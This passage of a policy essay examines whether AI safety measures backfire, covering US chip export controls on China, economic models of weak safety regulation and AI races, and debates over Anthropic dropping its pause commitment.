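The intervener can also make the rule less burdensome for people who cooperate. In 1992 the Fish and Wildlife Service drafted guidelines that roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect for each woodpecker colony. In 1995 it began promising owners who protected their existing birds that it would not restrict them further if more arrived. In a 2004 draft, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael found little early felling in data from the 1990s. They did not isolate the effect of the new terms, but owners who expect fewer restrictions have less reason to cut trees early to keep woodpeckers away.

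## US chip export controls on China

American export controls on chips are the largest sudden restriction any government has placed on AI developers, because they apply to every lab in China at once. Their stated purpose is national security. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, calling in September 2022 for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The main rules followed a month later. Critics argue that the controls have backfired by pushing China to build a chip industry that will outlast them, much as China's own restriction on rare earths helped new suppliers elsewhere.

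CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists three US goals: to hold back Chinese AI by cutting off the best chips, to stop China from making such chips itself, and to stop it from developing the machines that make them. The controls could achieve one of these goals and backfire on another.

Some people also defend the controls on safety grounds. They share the view Toner described, that a few leading labs are safer than many, and add that American labs with a comfortable lead can do more testing. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges AI safety advocates to approach the restrictions carefully and describes a lot of confusion about them. The safety case depends on the security case, because controls that left China with more computing power than it would otherwise have had would fail on both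 grounds.

### From Huawei to rented chips

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department accused Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, of evading sanctions on Iran and barred American companies from supplying it without a licence. Huawei could still buy many American chips made abroad, and could still design its own and have them made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips. By the time the department closed these gaps in May and August 2020, Huawei had built an enormous stockpile. The controls still hurt it badly. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, its revenue fell by 28.5% in 2021, and early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones, compared with 240 million in 2019.

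On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls from individual companies to all of China, banning sales of AI chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100 and of much of the equipment for making advanced chips. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the most advanced chipmaking machines, adopted similar controls.

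The Trump administration has changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. The Commerce Department blocked it in April 2025 and promised licences for it in July, but the Chinese government then told companies not to buy it. In December 2025 Trump offered China the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had sold them no H200s by mid-May 2026, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

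Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting time on American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centres outside the United States to have a licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must also apply for licences to buy the most advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

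### The argument that the controls backfired

For decades the Chinese government urged companies to buy Chinese chips, but most preferred foreign ones because they were better. The controls gave these companies their own reason to switch, since anyone who relied on Nvidia might lose access at any time. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes this as the most important effect, because Chinese chipmakers could now plan around customers who had little choice but to stay. The companies' shift resembles a coalition reaction, though most studies of sanctions measure this reaction in the opinions of ordinary citizens.

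Reliable customers make it safer to invest, and Huawei also had state support. *Backfire*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), estimates that the government provided about $30 billion to help Huawei buy two chip plants and build at least three more (Balbontin, 2025). Huawei also spent an average of 20% of its revenue on research between 2019 and 2023, more than almost all of its competitors.

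The last step in the argument is that China's new chip industry will remain if the controls end. Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 is good evidence for this. Brookings argues that Chinese officials saw the United States allow the H20, then ban it once the Chinese lab DeepSeek had used it well, and concluded that no American chip was safe to depend on. China had done something similar when it kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years, at some cost to its own shops, while a Chinese network caught up. Brookings' earlier commentary *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) recommended selling China good chips, though not the best ones, so that it would have less reason to develop its own.

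Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Balbontin estimates that American companies, including Intel and Qualcomm, lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024, and they would also gain if the government relaxed the rules. Brookings discloses that Google, which designs its own AI chips, is a donor, and says that donors do not influence its findings. American labs have an interest in keeping the controls, because they face weaker competition while their Chinese rivals are short of chips.

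None of this makes the argument wrong, but it may explain why some versions count lost American sales, a cost to the country imposing the controls, as backfire. The controls backfired only if China ended up stronger in the ways they were meant to prevent.

Balbontin's evidence on that point is mixed. Huawei kept its position in telecoms equipment and built an operating system that now runs on more than a billion devices. But its share of global smartphone shipments fell from 20% in 2019 to almost nothing and had recovered only to 4% by the end of 2024. Its total revenue had not fully recovered either.

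The Mate 60 Pro, the phone that made Huawei's comeback famous after its release in August 2023, is also less impressive when compared with Huawei's earlier phones. Its main chip was made with a 7-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean more advanced generations). Huawei had already sold phones with 7-nanometre chips in 2018, when Apple was the only other company doing so. Five years later it had returned to the same generation, with chips made by a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, instead of TSMC. This made Huawei more independent, but probably not stronger than it would have been without the controls.

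### Market share and total supply

Market shares are the most quoted figures in this debate. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives estimates for the first half of 2026 from IDC, a market-research firm. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 and Huawei's rose by about 270,000, so Huawei's growth made up for roughly half of Nvidia's decline. Smaller Chinese companies also sold more, and AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of the IDC report, says total shipments grew 19% over the year.

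Other estimates differ widely. The brokerage Bernstein predicted that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% in 2026, and Brookings put American companies' share at "exactly zero" in June, which is hard to reconcile with IDC's count. According to the Chinese news report *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (凤凰网, 2026), IDC did not say which Nvidia products it included.

Even a perfect estimate of market share would not show whether the controls had reduced China's computing power. In this invented example, Huawei is the only Chinese supplier and the figures are units of computing power:

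| | Last year, with controls | This year, with controls | This year, without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| Huawei | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Huawei's share | 25% | 60% | 10% |

Huawei has tripled its output in a year and now dominates the market. China has 25% more new computing power than it had last year, but only half of what it would have had without the controls. Huawei's extra 20 units replace less than a third of the 70 that Nvidia would have sold. On this measure, the controls would backfire only if Huawei's extra output were larger than the lost imports. Part of the rise in Huawei's share also comes from the fall in imports. With imports down to 20 units, its share would be 33% even if it still made only 10.

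The same table shows that the critics are partly right. If the United States stopped all sales tomorrow, China would be left with 30 units, compared with 10 if the earlier controls had never existed. The controls can therefore reduce China's computing power and still make the country harder to cut off.

The real shortfall is probably large. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, estimates each company's total computing power by multiplying the performance of its chips by the number it was likely to make. Even on the generous assumption that Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, they would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output. This comparison overstates China's loss, since most of Nvidia's output would never have gone there. But China accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls.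 If it would still have bought even a tenth of Nvidia's computing power, that would be two and a half times what Huawei's two million chips would provide.

McGuire published these forecasts in December 2025, and his forecast for quantity has been fairly accurate so far. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Huawei would ship about 1.14 million chips that year, slightly more than his central assumption of one million and far below two million. He may have been too pessimistic about quality. He expected Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips to have less raw processing power than its best existing chip, the 910C, but industry analysts told the Associated Press that the new chips are roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures.

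### Why Huawei cannot simply make more

Banning chip sales to China gives Huawei customers, but banning sales of chipmaking machines limits how many of them it can supply. The most important machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. SMIC was due to receive its first in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would otherwise have bought many more, and would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. This is speculative, but SMIC had the money and the government's support. Instead, it has struggled to get beyond 7 nanometres.

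Memory is another bottleneck. McGuire cites an estimate that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million of the processors at the heart of its AI chips in 2025, but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Many of the processors were also made outside China. TSMC produced nearly three million of them in 2023 and 2024 for buyers that concealed their links to Huawei, enough for almost 1.5 million 910C chips, which use two each. Some of Huawei's growth therefore came from evading the controls and is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do.

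These supply limits weaken the claim that Nvidia's absence funds Huawei's growth. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Because Huawei can already sell everything it makes, it would lose few orders if Nvidia returned. But it would probably have to lower its prices, and investors might be less willing to finance its next factory.

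Chinese companies have also described the shortage. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access to computing power "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Executives have an interest in blaming foreign rules for delays, but bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Kok and colleagues quote an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms.

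There is some evidence against a general shortage of chips in China. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips were unused in 2025, many of them in data centres that state-owned companies ran badly. Poor management could leave good labs short of chips while others wasted them.

Beijing is also responsible for part of the shortage. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, which is similar to the H200. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong are therefore equivalent to about a million 910Cs, or nearly a year of Huawei's output. McGuire thought that Beijing had refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic, to get permission for better chips. That explanation looks weaker now, because the United States offered much better chips and Beijing still kept most of them out. If the earlier controls caused this distrust, as Brookings argues,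 they are still indirectly reducing China's computing power even where Washington has relaxed them.

The evidence makes it very likely that China has less computing power than it would have had without the controls, so they have not backfired on this measure.

### Chinese AI models

The controls have had a much smaller effect on the quality of Chinese models. In July 2025 AI Frontiers judged that the controls had not seriously slowed the models' improvement, since Chinese and American models scored about equally well on standard tests. By June 2026 Brookings described Chinese models as months behind the best American ones and attributed the lag to the shortage of computing power. After almost four years of controls, supporters of the policy had reason to hope for a longer lag.

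Chinese labs kept up partly by using American chips. DeepSeek relied on the H20 while it was legal, and other companies rented chips abroad. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia remained dominant in training the most advanced models even after Chinese suppliers had taken more than half the market. The November rule will therefore be a better test of export controls than anything before it. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, expected the computing power that Chinese firms could rent overseas to nearly triple by the end of 2027.

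Chinese labs also learned to get more out of limited computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to better use of memory and to training data that other AI models had generated. If scarcity forced labs to find methods they would otherwise have missed, the controls could in theory have made Chinese models better than they would have been without controls. This seems unlikely, because a lab with plenty of chips can use the same methods and get more out of them. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint.

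Running a model for millions of users also takes a lot of chips. DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it could not meet demand. The controls may therefore have limited the use of Chinese models more than their quality.

### What was already under way before 2022

China's push for its own chips began long before the controls. China set up a national chip fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan aimed for Chinese producers to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) uses this history to argue that the controls did not cause the push. Huawei had been preparing for American restrictions since 2012, when a congressional report criticised it, and SMIC was developing the process behind the Mate 60 chip by early 2020. Much of what people describe as China's response to the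 October 2022 controls would therefore have happened anyway.

But some of the earlier work was a response to earlier American controls. The United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei a year later. After these shocks, according to CSIS, China began to treat independence in chips as a matter of national security as well as industrial policy. One large memory-chip maker soon had more than 800 staff working full-time to remove American parts and equipment from its supply chain. Someone judging only the October 2022 rules can treat this work as part of the baseline, but it has to be counted as an effect when judging the whole campaign since 2018.

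State money had also achieved little without willing customers. By 2025 Chinese producers supplied only about 30% of the country's chips, well short of the 70% target. After years of subsidies, Chinese toolmakers had just 10–15% of their home market before the controls, but they had 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. This rise is the best evidence that the controls sped up China's independence. The figures for AI chips are less convincing. A newsletter, *Where Are They Now*, puts Chinese suppliers' share at under 10% in 2020 and 41% in 2025, but that share would have risen even if Chinese output had stayed the same, because the controls removed so many imports. Many American toolmakers, by contrast, were still selling more to China each year, so Chinese toolmakers must have grown even faster to gain share.

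CSIS thinks most of these gains are in equipment for older chips. China still depends on foreign machines and memory for the most advanced chips, though scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine using parts from old ASML machines. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China to be more than 70% self-sufficient across the whole chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. China missed a 70% target in 2025, but it now has customers who want the plan to work.

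China's chip industry is probably smaller and less advanced than it would have been without the controls, but also less dependent on Dutch and American machines. The controls have therefore done reasonably well at denying China advanced chips and the ability to make them, two of the goals CSIS lists. They have probably backfired on the third, because Chinese toolmakers are growing faster than they otherwise would have. This verdict could change if those toolmakers learn to make the most advanced machines years earlier than they would have without the controls, since that would also reduce China's shortage of computing power.

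People who support the controls on safety grounds have another reason to care about China's independence from American chips. If the two governments ever agreed to limit AI development, the United States could enforce the agreement by threatening to withhold chips from China. That leverage shrinks as China learns to do without American chips, and Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that offering to sell them again will not restore it.

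## Models in which a safety rule makes AI less safe

Even a very mild rule can backfire, at least in theory, though most warnings about backfire concern drastic action like the American chip controls. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model in which a minimum safety standard lowers safety because it is set slightly below what companies would have achieved anyway. Such a model can't show that any real rule has backfired, but it does show which assumptions lead to a backfire, so that someone writing a rule can check whether they hold.

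### A developer and a specialist

Many AI products pass through two companies. A general developer, G, trains a large model, and a specialist, D, adapts it for a particular job, such as screening patients. G brings the technology to a safety level *b₀*, and D then raises that level to *b₁*. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue in proportions they agree on in advance. Each company pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement.

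As an example, suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, that the companies split it equally, and that both cost parameters are 1. Then

*G earns b₁ − b₀²*

*D earns b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²*

Without regulation, D adds 0.5 to whatever G provides, because any further improvement would cost D more than its share of the extra revenue. G stops at 0.5 for the same reason. The finished product has a safety level of 1.0, and each company earns 0.75.

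Now a regulator requires D's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.9, below the 1.0 it already reaches. The rule lets G spend nothing on safety and leave D to meet the standard alone. D would make a profit of 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 by doing all the work and nothing by abandoning the product, so it does the work. G earns 0.9 instead of 0.75, and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

Any minimum between 0.75 and 1.0 has this effect. With a minimum below 0.75, G would earn less than it does now if it spent nothing, so it doesn't change its spending. The product loses the most safety, almost a quarter, when the minimum is just above 0.75.

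The table applies the same formulas to other rules.

| Rule | Safety from G (*b₀*) | Final safety (*b₁*) | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimum of 0.9 on D | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Minimum of 1.2 on D | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Minimum of 0.6 on G | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Minimums of 0.6 on G and 1.2 on D | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A stricter minimum on D does raise safety, but G still does as little as it can without driving D out, and keeps all the profit. Minimums on both companies make the product safer and both companies richer than they would be without regulation.

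They could not have reached that outcome with just a promise. If G voluntarily went to 0.6, D would stop at 1.1, because that would earn it 0.85 instead of 0.84. G would be left with 0.74, less than if it had never made the effort. The law stops D from breaking the deal, which makes G's extra work worthwhile. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device and suggest it may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

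### What the backfire depends on

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum on the specialist alone will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. A minimum backfires if it is lower than the safety level without regulation and G earns more by doing the least that keeps D in business than it would without the rule. The range of harmful minimums widens as G's share of the revenue grows. If G received a quarter of the revenue in the example, the range would shrink to between 0.875 and 1.0.

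The example also keeps the split fixed, while in the paper the companies bargain over it after the regulator announces the rule. The rule can still backfire under bargaining, even though D could foresee the danger and demand a larger share. In the paper's own example, where revenue is half as large and the companies choose the split that maximises their combined earnings, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49. The backfire also appears in a version where companies invest in performance as well as safety. Across almost 50,000 simulated games, it occurred when the rule was weak and fell mostly on the specialist.

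*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead finds that a minimum standard never lowers safety investment, in a model where one developer sells to several competing firms. This holds whether the standard applies to the developer or to the firms. The main reason seems to be how the firms respond when the developer does less. In the first model, D adds a fixed 0.5, so anything G leaves out is missing from the final product unless a rule makes D replace it. Tsoy's firms aim for a fixed level of safety and make up any shortfall themselves, so a minimum below that level changes nothing. They also negotiate the developer's fee after seeing how much safety work it has done, and pay less if it has left them more to do.

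Which model is more realistic probably depends on the contract. A company that can test a model before agreeing a price is closer to Tsoy's firms, while a hospital that has signed a long contract and then finds its supplier has stopped improving safety is closer to D.

The model by Laufer and colleagues also leaves out three things that matter for AI:

- Rival developers. G can exploit D only because D has no exit option. If another developer offered a model with a safety level of 0.5, D could switch to it and earn 0.75 instead of 0.09. Exit options usually make an intervention more likely to backfire, but here they would prevent it.
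- Weak enforcement. The model assumes that D always obeys. If G spent nothing because it expected D to meet the 0.9 standard, and D then ignored the rule, safety would fall to 0.5.
- Catastrophic risk. Safety in the model is a quality that customers pay for. A disaster that mostly harmed other people would give neither company much reason to prevent it. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes.

### Penalties in a race

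G and D work on the same product, but frontier labs also race each other, and precautions take time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this race with a population of teams that compete in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy whichever teams do best. A team that skips precautions works *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of losing everything in a setback.

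In a short race, the prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two safe teams share the prize equally, and so do two unsafe teams, but the unsafe ones finish *s* times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*. Safety is therefore better for the teams as a group if

*s × (1 − p) < 1*

But an unsafe team always beats a safe one. Against one safe rival and one unsafe rival, a safe team wins half a prize in total, while an unsafe team wins one and a half, if it avoids a setback. Teams therefore settle on safety by themselves only if

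*3 × s × (1 − p) < 1*

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the first condition requires a risk above 33% and the second a risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, all the teams would do better if everyone were careful, but they race recklessly, so penalising unsafe teams helps. Above 78%, a penalty is unnecessary. Below 33%, the teams do better on average by taking the risk, and a penalty makes them worse off.

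In a long race, what teams earn along the way matters more than the prize, and teams are sometimes more cautious than is good for them. In those cases, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging them to take risks.

A follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compares penalties with rewards. In its model, safe teams can give up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. Penalties usually work better in the middle range of risk, and strong ones can work even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. When the risk is low, however, penalties, unlike rewards, can suppress fast development that would have left the teams better off. The paper therefore recommends rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and penalties when it is clearly high.

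These results are weaker evidence of backfire than they may seem. When a penalty does harm in the low-risk range, it lowers the teams' average winnings but still makes unsafe development less common. The calculation also leaves out people outside the race. If a setback could hurt them, penalties would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

People may also respond less to risk than the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development that was 1.5 times as fast. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The short-race formula predicts unsafe choices at 60% and safe ones at 90%, although the experiment did not match its assumptions exactly. But unsafe choices were about equally common at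 both levels. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also seemed to make them more likely to choose it. If labs behave similarly, a penalty on one lab may achieve little while its rivals are still developing AI unsafely.

### Information about rivals

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities, or even about their own. This suggests that transparency can do harm, though it is usually the mildest rule on offer and few people expect it to backfire.

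Each team in this model has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and its project then ends in disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, and at 1 the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 2, the probability of disaster depends on what the teams know:

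- If neither team knows any capabilities, the probability is zero. Giving up a little safety improves a team's chance of winning by too little to justify the extra danger.
- If each team knows only its own capability, the probability is 1/3, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in contention.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the probability is 5/12. A leader whose capability is 0.3 higher than its rival's can afford a safety level of only 0.3. If it were any more careful, the rival could win by dropping all precautions.

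This order changes if enmity is only 0.5 and *µ* is 0.5. The probabilities are then 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with full information, so no information is still safest, but full information is now safer than private information.

The result concerns knowledge of how capable each team is, so it is a poor argument against rules that reveal what precautions labs take. California's SB 53 mostly requires safety plans and incident reports, from which a rival can learn much less about how far ahead a lab is.

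Each team in this model also makes a single choice, so it can't react to its rival. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can react, and information about a rival's conduct makes the race safer. Two firms keep advancing until they decide to stop for good, while the risk of a disaster that would ruin both grows. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they find out only after a long enough delay, both may race until disaster strikes.

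However, somewhat faster news can do harm when each firm has only moderate trust that its rival is rational enough to stop at all, because each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Even faster news removes that temptation. A regulator who improved monitoring only a little could therefore make the race more dangerous, and the remedy would be to improve it further.

### When a stricter rule is the remedy

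In the first example, a minimum of 0.9 on the specialist lowers safety, while a minimum of 1.2 leaves the product safer than it was before any rule. A regulator who followed the common advice to start with a modest rule might choose 0.9, see safety fall, and conclude that regulation does not work. The usual warning signs would also be missing, since no work would move to another supplier, nobody would necessarily protest, and the regulator could repeal the rule at any time.

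A strict rule can also target the wrong thing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs going through a period of very rapid progress, with numbers taken partly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times as much as before, lowers the probability to 53.6%. A common limit on the computing power used to make models more capable lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 4.1%. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts.

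Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model, audits can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but they don't slow the race because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. The accord would therefore be weak but wouldn't backfire.

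A rule can be too strict. In the example with G and D, any minimum on D between 1.0 and 4.0 raises safety. Above 4.0, revenue no longer covers the cost of the safety work, so the companies abandon the product. Tsoy also warns that a very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market or discourage firms from using AI. Whether people would then be safer depends on what they used instead.

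## Whether pausing AI development would backfire

A pause is the strictest kind of safety rule, because it stops labs from building more capable models. One lab could pause by itself, one country could make all its labs pause, or governments could agree to pause together and inspect each other's data centres. People often argue about "a pause" without saying which kind they mean, although the objections to each are different. If one lab pauses, for instance, rivals can quickly take over its work. Hardly anyone could do that under a worldwide pause, where the main worry is how much power governments would need to enforce it.

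### One lab pausing alone

In 2023 Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. One of its researchers, in a post that year titled *RSPs are pauses done right*, presented such "responsible scaling policies" as a more concrete proposal than pause campaigners were offering.

Anthropic dropped the commitment in a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument has four premises, the last of which Anthropic leaves unstated:

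1. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, not on any one of them.
2. Rivals would carry on, and at least some of them are less careful.
3. A lab that stops loses its ability to do useful safety research.
4. By staying in the race, the lab does not speed up its rivals enough to outweigh the good it does.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second depends on which rival gains. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices, ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the European company Mistral. If Anthropic's customers moved mostly to OpenAI, a pause might achieve little, but by the break-even condition it would also do little harm.

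Whether the third premise holds depends on how long the pause lasts. A lab that paused for three months would still have its staff, its money and models close to the best available, but after three years its safety researchers would be studying obsolete systems.

The fourth is the most doubtful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks it is still worthwhile because other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices once they see that those practices help Anthropic recruit. But a leading lab's new model puts pressure on rivals to beat it, and some of that pressure would disappear if the leader paused.

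Anthropic has a good argument that a long pause by one lab would achieve little, but a weaker argument that such a pause would leave the world less safe. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, and it would wait only while it had a significant lead. In the second, all its competitors have strong protections and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither situation applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back most.

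### Thresholds that nobody wants to cross

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, has a second argument that does not depend on rivals. Under the old policy, once Anthropic declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds, it would have had to adopt extremely expensive protections or stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this a perverse incentive not to declare the thresholds crossed. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, although he does not think it led Anthropic to any unreasonable decisions.

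Karnofsky also doubts that a threshold can give a clear signal. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against people using its models to make weapons, because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large experiment, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects labs to spend a long time unable to show either, and thinks that a lab that stopped during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm.

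A strict rule could plausibly backfire this way, since a company that avoids finding a danger will not guard against it. But the incentive comes from letting the company judge itself. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy brings in outside reviewers, but they can only comment. Karnofsky also credits the old policy with pushing the whole company to build defences against misuse that it would not otherwise have built.

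### What dropping the pledge cost

Critics of the change make three main replies, the first of which concerns trust. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned included one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. One critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and others say people chose careers on that understanding. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that it was responsible for the impression it gave. That answer may clear Anthropic of breaking a contract, but it doesn't restore trust. Labs negotiating a joint pause would have to believe each other's promises, and Anthropic's are now less credible.

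Karnofsky also had a personal interest in this argument, because Anthropic had a great deal of money to lose by pausing and he is married to its president. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it carefully, especially since any lab could use it. Each lab can believe it is more careful than some rival, and if they all reason this way, none will ever pause.

Critics also fear that other labs will now be less willing to pause. Karnofsky thinks little was lost, because no frontier lab would have stopped for long on its own, and he hopes regulators will conclude they cannot leave pausing to companies. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was describing a wider retreat. Anthropic may have made it easier for other labs to retreat too, but commercial pressure would explain this just as well.

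*The MisAnthropic Statement* combined these complaints. The Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, organised the statement and published it on 18 November 2026. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The pledges are weaker, but "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic announced the new policy and published it with a list of changes.

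The signatories included Nate Soares, who thinks AI could destroy civilisation, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. They can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved and still disagree about whether it should pause. The statement had no visible effect on investors, who bought more than $81 billion of Anthropic's shares the next day in the largest initial public offering ever.

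Less than two weeks later, Anthropic did slow down a little on its own. It paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The statement probably deserves little credit for this, because Amodei had been calling for slower progress since September.

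Anthropic's training delay is too short to test whether a pause by one lab backfires. Its researchers will keep working during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but thinks this figure is slightly too low.

### One country pausing

A government can pause all the labs in its territory at once, so none loses ground to a domestic rival. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made the best-known argument that such a pause would still backfire. She assumed that some Western countries would pause while others carried on, and predicted that safety research would weaken, work would move to less careful places, and AI capabilities would jump suddenly when the pause ended.

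Her first prediction was that a pause would hamper alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers make progress by trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could already align fairly well. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. In her view, their theories did little good and may have misled the field.

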